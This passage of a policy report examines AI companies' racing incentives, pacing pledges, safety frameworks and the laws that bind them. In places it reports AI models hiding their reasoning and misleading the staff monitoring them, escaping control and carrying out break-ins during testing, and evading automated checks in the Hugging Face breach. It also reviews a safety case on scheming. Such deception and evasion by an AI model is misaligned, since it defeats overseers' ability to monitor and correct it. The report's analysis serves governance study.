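Altman agreed the same day and promised to match the first step. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter and notes that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had taken the opposite view two days earlier. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

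### What the companies changed

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguished embedded evaluators from the other two steps. A company that invites evaluators in gives up money, confidentiality and freedom to manage, which makes the promise credible. The other two steps are requests that would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and they depend on governments.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun working with embedded evaluators, but Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that neither company gives them an employee's full access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this work, and that METR received money from Open Philanthropy, whose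 co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties don't show that any evaluator has softened a finding, but a competitor would want to know about them when deciding whether to trust an evaluator.

Signs of a slower pace that autumn are harder to find. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training, so his promise required little and the launches did not break it.

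On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says Anthropic will use the time to strengthen security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The company also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

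Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the best case against giving Anthropic much credit. No outsider knew the original date or will see the new one, and Anthropic decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock market listing, where it told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. The critic accepts that a delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

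Amodei also asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in this way, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own wait. The request could come from a company that wanted to look cautious without being slowed down, or from one that was willing to wait much longer if its rivals had to wait too.

### Why each company races

A table with invented numbers shows how two developers can both prefer to slow down and still both race. A and B compete for $100 billion in profits. They split the profits equally if they move at the same speed, but if only one races, it takes $70 billion. Each also expects to lose money to accidents: $10 billion if both delay, $20 billion if one races and $30 billion if both do. The table gives what each has left, in billions of dollars.

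| | B delays | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A 40, B 40 | A 10, B 50 |
| **A races** | A 50, B 10 | A 20, B 20 |

If B delays, A earns $50 billion by racing and $40 billion by delaying. If B races, A earns $20 billion by racing and $10 billion by delaying. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so they end up with $20 billion each when they could have had $40 billion. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A company that believes its rival's promise to delay still gains $10 billion by breaking its own, so a promise to slow down if everyone else does, like the one Anthropic made in June, is worth little by itself.

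A penalty changes this if someone can detect the cheating, and a fine of realistic size works only if detection is reliable. With a fine F and a chance d of getting caught, racing stops being profitable once d × F exceeds $10 billion. If inspectors catch 80% of cheats, the fine must exceed $12.5 billion. If they catch 10%, it must exceed $100 billion, which is as much as the whole market is worth, and no court is likely to impose that.

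Verification can help even without a fine if the companies will keep competing for years. If the figures are annual, a company that cheats gains $10 billion for each year it goes unnoticed, but once its rival finds out and races too, it earns $20 billion a year less than it would under the deal. One year of secret racing is then profitable only if the competition ends within six months of the discovery. An executive who expects whichever company builds superintelligence first to win permanently might well believe the competition will end that soon.

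A warning that convinced A that racing would add more than $20 billion to its own expected losses would be enough alone to make A delay, even if B raced. In the table, racing adds $10 billion to those losses, so a warning that raised A's estimate to $15 billion would not change its decision.

Coxon and his former employer probably disagree most about how much one company's restraint would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may still race if he believes that others would carry on, so that his own company's restraint would barely lower the risk. Amodei goes further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his essay of 30 November 2026, says that Anthropic was founded on the idea that a careful company could reduce the total risk by getting others to copy its practices. On that view, Anthropic's racing reduces the danger, though he concedes that being ahead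 also speeds up the field. Zvi objects that Anthropic draws competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety, and that even its safety practices fall far short of what is needed. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators supports Amodei, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed supports Zvi, but neither shows what the industry would have done without Anthropic.

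### The evidence on incentives

On 22 September, two days after the escape that led OpenAI to pause training, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the pause hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so he calls a six-week delay substantial, since it would use up half of a three-month lead.

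Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest on record. Its prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Axios estimated in July that 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a company should not set the rules of the AI race while it is winning and preparing to sell shares.

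Investors have not clearly punished caution, however. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy it, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Still, the rise makes it difficult to argue that a listed company can't delay a release by six weeks.

Agreements between competitors to limit what they produce can break American antitrust law, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly looks a lot like one. According to an article in Lawfare, a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise legal concerns. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had reported similar fears inside the companies a year earlier.

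Amodei wants the government to consider an exemption. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said none was needed and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together on safety for several weeks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The law has evidently not kept the companies from talking, but it could still deter them from agreeing on dates or limits, which is what would slow them down.

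In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to reduce the problem. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses certain work, and other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work until they have adequate safeguards. The developers could agree to this among themselves or all hire the same auditor, or the law could require them to pause. A legal requirement would remove most of the antitrust risk because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other.

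In the table, the two companies still do better if both delay than if both race, unless an outsider that refuses to slow down, such as a Chinese developer, takes more than $20 billion from each of them. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, a delay of weeks should leave the American companies ahead, but a delay of a year might not. He rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

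The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the idea an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation had some basis, because Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports as well as cooperation on safety. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* finds a conflict between these aims. It describes a model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between a leader and a laggard. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Greater fear of a catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting, but cutting its supply of chips does not. Giving Beijing evidence about accidents might therefore do more for a slowdown than export controls, which Amodei's first essay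 discussed at greater length.

Donald Trump turned down the request within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." A government that believes this has little reason to accept any deal that risks losing the race, and without the government's backing, American developers have nobody to penalize any of them that cheat. Later that month, his administration did agree with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the channel does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

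### Staff who would stop training

On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*, staff described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, staff had found the models difficult or impossible to control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that some staff believed the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future models for internal use only.

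Two dozen sources is a large number for one news story, though they are a small fraction of the thousands of people who work at the two companies. The accounts do not give the number who favoured each remedy. The report is more believable because OpenAI had already disclosed in September that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It is also more specific than Coxon's post, since it describes a fault that an evaluator could look for.

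OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Its first point is right, as models at both companies had shown by carrying out break-ins during testing. If a model is dangerous even inside the company, its developer should hesitate to train it at all, as some of the staff were saying. But withholding a model does at least keep it out of criminals' reach, so an executive would be wrong to use Anthropic's point to argue that withholding achieves little.

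Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and the published replies don't address this directly. Anthropic announced its delay in pretraining six days after the report, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions the delay in its account of the Axios story. But Anthropic had made that decision by October, so the report did not cause it, though the staff's warning may have influenced earlier discussions inside the company.

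### A proposal for common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a more concrete proposal on 22 November. Developers would compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (piece of text), and agree not to cross certain limits until they could monitor AI better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures he published. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on text from OpenAI's private code. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 37%. That probability rises to 47% at 0.76 and 50%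 at 0.69.

A perplexity limit is easier to write into an agreement than "unchecked progress", but Pachocki acknowledged its weaknesses. Developers test on different data, and letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without changing its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and keep improving its models by other means. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he didn't specify what improvement in monitoring would allow developers to proceed, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he didn't name a first limit or a date either, and that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider the companies' scores directly comparable.

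On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a company proposal. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, the first of which would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and reports that they asked other developers to make the same commitment. OpenAI did change its conduct by publishing the perplexity scores, which gave competitors information it had kept secret. The rest was an offer, and no rival had publicly accepted it by the end of November.

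### A race in which information makes things worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a model suggesting that showing rivals how far ahead or behind one is might itself be dangerous. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the team's safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone.

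A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore gives up as long as

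s ≤ Δ / e

and the leader chooses the highest level of safety that meets this condition. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, that level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams dislike each other half as much, it falls to 40%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1 while e stays at 1, it rises to 90%.

When teams know one another's skill, the average risk rises. If skill can be anything from 0 to 1 and e = 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, both choose a safety level of 0.5. Once they know everyone's skill, the average safety level drops to a third and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because many races are close and close races are very dangerous. Adding a third team when no one knows anyone's skill raises the chance of disaster by the same amount.

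In this model, OpenAI's perplexity scores could do harm if all competitors learn from them is how close they are. The scores do good if they lead to a limit that everyone observes, because the companies need a common measure to know whether anyone has crossed it. The model can't represent such an agreement, since each team chooses its own level of safety.

It also assumes that there is one race with one winner and that safety always slows development. In 2026 the lead changed hands repeatedly, and no launch ended the competition. The delays after the Hugging Face break-in also suggest that neglecting safety can slow a developer down. The year's events fit the prediction that closely matched rivals will feel unable to be cautious, but the evidence comes mostly from the rivals' own statements, and a company that simply wanted to keep going would make the same statements.

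### Warnings that a rival doubts

In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, teams can learn about each other's skill but not about the danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper, examines what happens when labs can learn about the danger. Two competing labs each have a private system that warns them of a coming danger. Each must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning from its rival has to consider whether the rival is exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

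The paper reports that labs can get stuck in what it calls a hysteresis trap, in which fear of losing their place in the race makes them set too high a risk threshold for acting. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. It also reports that a lab that discloses only its most alarming evidence, to make the danger look worse, can destroy trust in the evidence it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify it.

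An invented example shows how selective disclosure does this. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious danger. Its rival runs a test that gives an alarming result 80% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the rival runs the test once and always reports the outcome, an alarming report raises the lab's estimate to 67%. If the lab instead assumes the rival ran five such tests and reported only the worst result, the same report raises its estimate to just 38%, because even without any danger there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five would be alarming. If the lab then runs the test itself and also gets an alarming result, its estimate rises to 83%.

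Such suspicion was common in the autumn of 2026, but it came mostly from people other than the leading rivals. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, wrote that calls for stricter safety could help the top companies keep their lead by letting them set everyone's rules. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by contrast, publicly accepted Amodei's warning. They had seen similar things in their own laboratories, as the paper would predict. But they sacrificed almost nothing by agreeing in public, so their agreement is weak evidence that they believed him enough to give up a lead.

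Anthropic's response to the Hugging Face disclosure is better evidence for the paper's second result. Anthropic could look for similar break-ins in its own test records, and it found some. Amodei's claim that AI is drastically speeding up AI research is much harder for a competitor to check, because the evidence is mostly inside Anthropic, and even harder for a government. The New Indian Express points out that, from outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance.

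In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), it would cover only models already on sale. The staff who spoke to Axios two months later were worried about unreleased models, which a rival could not check under such a deal.

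## Do company safety frameworks and laws make warnings binding?

Many developers have publicly promised what they will do if tests show that a model is dangerous. California and the European Union have turned some of these promises into legal duties, and New York will do so in January 2027. But the developers wrote the promises and can change them. Competing developers had not agreed on a common limit by the end of November 2026, so a warning about a model still went to the company that wanted to sell it.

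### If a test shows X, do Y

A promise of this kind specifies a trigger and the action that follows. In April 2024, OpenAI's leaders agreed to launch an older version of GPT-4o if tests of the new one found anything alarming. Such an agreement avoids an argument in the last week before a launch, when delay is most disruptive. It also makes the evaluator's job easier than that of the engineers who warned against launching Challenger, because she only has to show that a result crossed an agreed threshold, and they had none.

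A safety rule fails if its trigger doesn't measure the danger. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company that monitors only the models it considers dangerous will miss the ones it has misjudged. Anthropic's 2025 bioweapons trial had an upper threshold that even perfect plans could not have reached, so a rule to stop at that threshold would never have taken effect.

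Breaking the promise also has to cost something. In the earlier worked example, the company was about $158 million better off releasing its model than delaying it, despite an 8.3% chance of harm. Suppose it had promised to delay after a failed test, and that breaking the promise would cost it R in fines, lost customers and resignations. Delay is then the cheaper choice when

p > (C − R) / (e × s × L)

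At 8.3%, the promise changes the decision only if R is more than $158 million. If the company can drop the promise without anyone noticing, R is close to zero.

### OpenAI's decision clauses

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a fairly mechanical rule against releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI reran its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place to see whether they had reduced the risk enough.

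In April 2025 OpenAI abandoned that method, calling it flawed. Its Safety Advisory Group now judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The criticism was fair, because a model that refuses a tester's plain request may still answer a clever jailbreak. But anyone who had the old scores could check whether OpenAI had followed its rule, and compliance is now a matter of judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, approved of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

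The chief executive can reject the group's advice. Employees can often find out whether he has, because they may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it makes no specific promise to publish the group's recommendation.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguard requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

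Fortune summarised this clause as meaning that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than that, because OpenAI would still need some safeguards. It also has some logic, since a filter on one model prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But being "more protective" than a rival is very easy if the rival has almost no protections. If every developer followed this clause, their standards could all fall to just above those of the least careful company, but no lower.

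OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified suitable safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI had not specified any. The framework's appendix gave example safeguards only for High capability, and OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Two weeks later, OpenAI published a post that rated Astra Critical under the existing framework and described the necessary safeguards. It began releasing the model two days after that. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework since.

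OpenAI chose the safeguards for Astra while it was preparing to launch the model. Deciding in advance is meant to set the standard before anyone knows which product it will delay. OpenAI can still argue that it obeyed the rule, because it paused some work on Astra in August and specified the safeguards before the release.

OpenAI also made two smaller changes in April 2025 that are relevant to the earlier cases. It moved persuasion risks out of the framework and said it would handle them through its usage policies and its rules for model behavior. Nine days later, it began rolling out the version of GPT-4o that flattered users. The old category mainly covered political and other large-scale persuasion and would probably not have stopped that update, but removing it left even less reason to block the launch over the testers' doubts. OpenAI also gave lower priority to safety drills, preferring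 to test its safeguards continuously. A drill can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to stop a test, which seems to have been part of the trouble in June 2026.

### Anthropic gives up the pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy went further than OpenAI's. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment, regardless of what its competitors did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

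Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed this unconditional commitment. It lists protections that Anthropic plans to adopt on its own and, separately, more ambitious ones that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain at least its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It will follow the industry-wide recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

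Anthropic now sets public goals, such as better security, in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and reports whether it has met them. It describes these as goals, not hard commitments. It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks their benefits justify the risk. An executive warned about a model must therefore be able to defend a decision to continue, but no particular test result obliges them to stop.

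In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which any company can do without a policy. The same month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This may be the more useful change, because people other than those who run the company can now request a second opinion.

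The old rule was becoming harder to satisfy when Anthropic replaced it. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, the company wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a formal argument about the risks of misalignment. Even without that requirement, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

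Anthropic had also made its policy easier to meet shortly before an earlier launch. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it is very hard to protect a model from skilled employees who already have access to it.

### For and against flexibility

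Anthropic argues for flexibility on the grounds that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledges that this had not happened by February 2026, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

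Fixed rules can also be badly designed. A threshold that looked sensible in 2023 may be impossible to measure in 2026, or may block a model that is harmless in practice. Executives also sometimes use their discretion to take less risk. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra although, as far as is known, no capability threshold required either decision.

A board member quoted by Semafor wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Odyssey, though, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he'll want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. Similarly, a developer can see early on that it ought to delay a dangerous model, but may feel pressure to release it once it has announced a launch date and investors are waiting.

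In the worked example, the value of discretion depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. A rigid rule would delay all 12 models, at a cost of $2.4 billion, to prevent one harm of $10 billion. A well-informed reviewer who counts everyone's losses could clear eight of the 11 harmless models and prevent the same harm for $800 million, saving $1.6 billion. A reviewer who counts only the company's losses would release all 12, as the company itself would, and leave society $7.6 billion worse off than under the rigid rule.

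In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to release and will now rely on arguments that it finds reasonable. He credits it with admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking the old commitments or changing them just before a launch. That is fair, but the new promise still gives less protection, because outsiders could see whether Anthropic had kept a promise to pause and will find it much harder to show that it was wrong to judge a model's benefits greater than its risks.

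A developer could keep most of its flexibility to revise its rules and still make last-minute changes difficult. For example, it could delay any weaker rule for 90 days and never apply it to a model already in testing. A badly set threshold could then delay one launch, but the company could correct the threshold before the next.

### How outsiders rate the documents

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of its authors were from the non-profit SaferAI. The paper gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

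| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the companies' best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who can challenge them. Most companies described serious steps like pausing development with phrases such as "may consider", and did not make clear who had the final say or could veto a decision. OpenAI's framework is clearer than most on this point because it names the chief executive as the decision-maker.

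The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check whether the company had followed its own rules. Governance should be easier to improve than the science of testing, because companies can copy these arrangements from banks and airlines.

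The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. It comes from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also worked on this study, so another group might have chosen different criteria. The researchers looked for written commitments, but a company can ignore a good framework or behave better than its framework requires. Anthropic's top score is also out of date, since two months later the company gave up its pledge to pause.

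A safety case should be more useful to a decision-maker than a general policy because it makes an argument about one model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) tests this on a published example, in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Google DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and awareness of its own situation to do so, and that tests showed Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

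Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. They praised its clarity and Google DeepMind's decision to publish it, but doubted that severe harm requires much stealth. Two software failures caused large losses without any deception. In 2012 a bad software change cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost at least an estimated $2 billion in Britain alone.

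CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. Both incidents show that someone with the right access can do enormous damage before anyone can intervene, which weakens the claim that ordinary oversight is enough. Because both were accidents, they don't show that a scheming model could do the same without being caught first.

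The reviewers also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research. They had little contact with the company, so it may have used the argument without telling them. If it didn't, even a perfect safety case would have had no effect on the release. A developer could make this clear by publishing which decision each safety case supports and what evidence would overturn it. Specifying that evidence matters here because Google DeepMind is trying to make its models more aware of their situation, which makes them more useful but undermines the argument.

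### The right to warn

Employees often know before anyone else that a company has broken a promise. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from those terms.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked for protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while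 many of the risks they worried about involved nothing illegal.

OpenAI's policy is to investigate reported breaches of its safety framework. In March 2026, Anthropic published a policy against retaliation that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. These policies are most useful when the company has a clear rule. Anthropic's safety framework now leaves more to judgement, so an employee who thinks the company should pause may have no violation to report.

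### What the laws require

| Measure | When it applies | What it requires | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report critical incidents, protect safety staff | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, but no power to block a release |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model |
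| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. They can lawfully change a framework, even to weaken a rule that has become inconvenient, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

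The fines are small for companies of this size. In the worked example, the company prefers to delay once the probability reaches 40%, and a $1 million fine would lower that threshold to 39.8%. Damage to the company's reputation would probably matter more, and so would plaintiffs' use of a proven violation in lawsuits against it.

Developers can also separate their legal duties from their more ambitious promises. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and calls its older Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI does commit in its legal framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also commits to recording why it accepted a risk and what conditions could invalidate that reasoning. Someone who later warns of one of those conditions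 can cite the company's own record, if they are allowed to see it.

Whether a framework binds a developer can depend on its wording. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying it needed those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods. The framework gives some support to both readings. It lists the safeguards for every High cyber model in large-scale internal use, but describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. There is no well-known case of California fining a developer under the law.

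Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law covers involve injury, death or catastrophic harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify because the agents tried to evade automated checks, but this is arguable. The messages that OpenAI's staff noticed in May probably would not have qualified.

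SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or breaking the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month and inform directors and officers every quarter. The law meets some of the demands of the 2024 letter, but it does not specifically protect an employee who goes to the press.

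The two employees who told OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring might have qualified for protection, depending on their jobs and how dangerous they thought the gap was. But the law doesn't require a company to act on a warning, which is what they needed. A quarterly report to directors would at least have let the board ask questions, although it could easily arrive after a launch.

**New York and Illinois.** The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have given some warnings legal force, since a developer that launched a model despite strong evidence of danger would have broken the law. The final version drops the ban and follows California's law more closely, though it has a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois relies on independent auditors, who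 can find out whether a company kept its promises even if no employee complains.

European Union law is the strongest of these. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and most of the leading companies have signed a code of practice that explains how. Under the code, signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and deaths within ten. Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower protection has also covered people who report violations of the AI Act.

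The European Commission can investigate a serious risk and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it does not approve models before release. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. In the worked example, the company would prefer to delay the release if it thought the chance of that fine was above about 26%.

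The Commission gained its enforcement powers only four months ago, two weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, so it is too early to judge whether it will use them against a major release. In the United States, the government used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 off the market in June, though lawmakers had not designed those controls for that purpose.

Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord after a summer of break-ins by AI models. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI already had a board committee that oversees safety, so the accord's outside auditor could be more valuable to it than the committee requirement. An auditor who could read the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations would learn whether the chief executive had followed them, but the accord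 gives the auditor no power to stop a launch if they were ignored.
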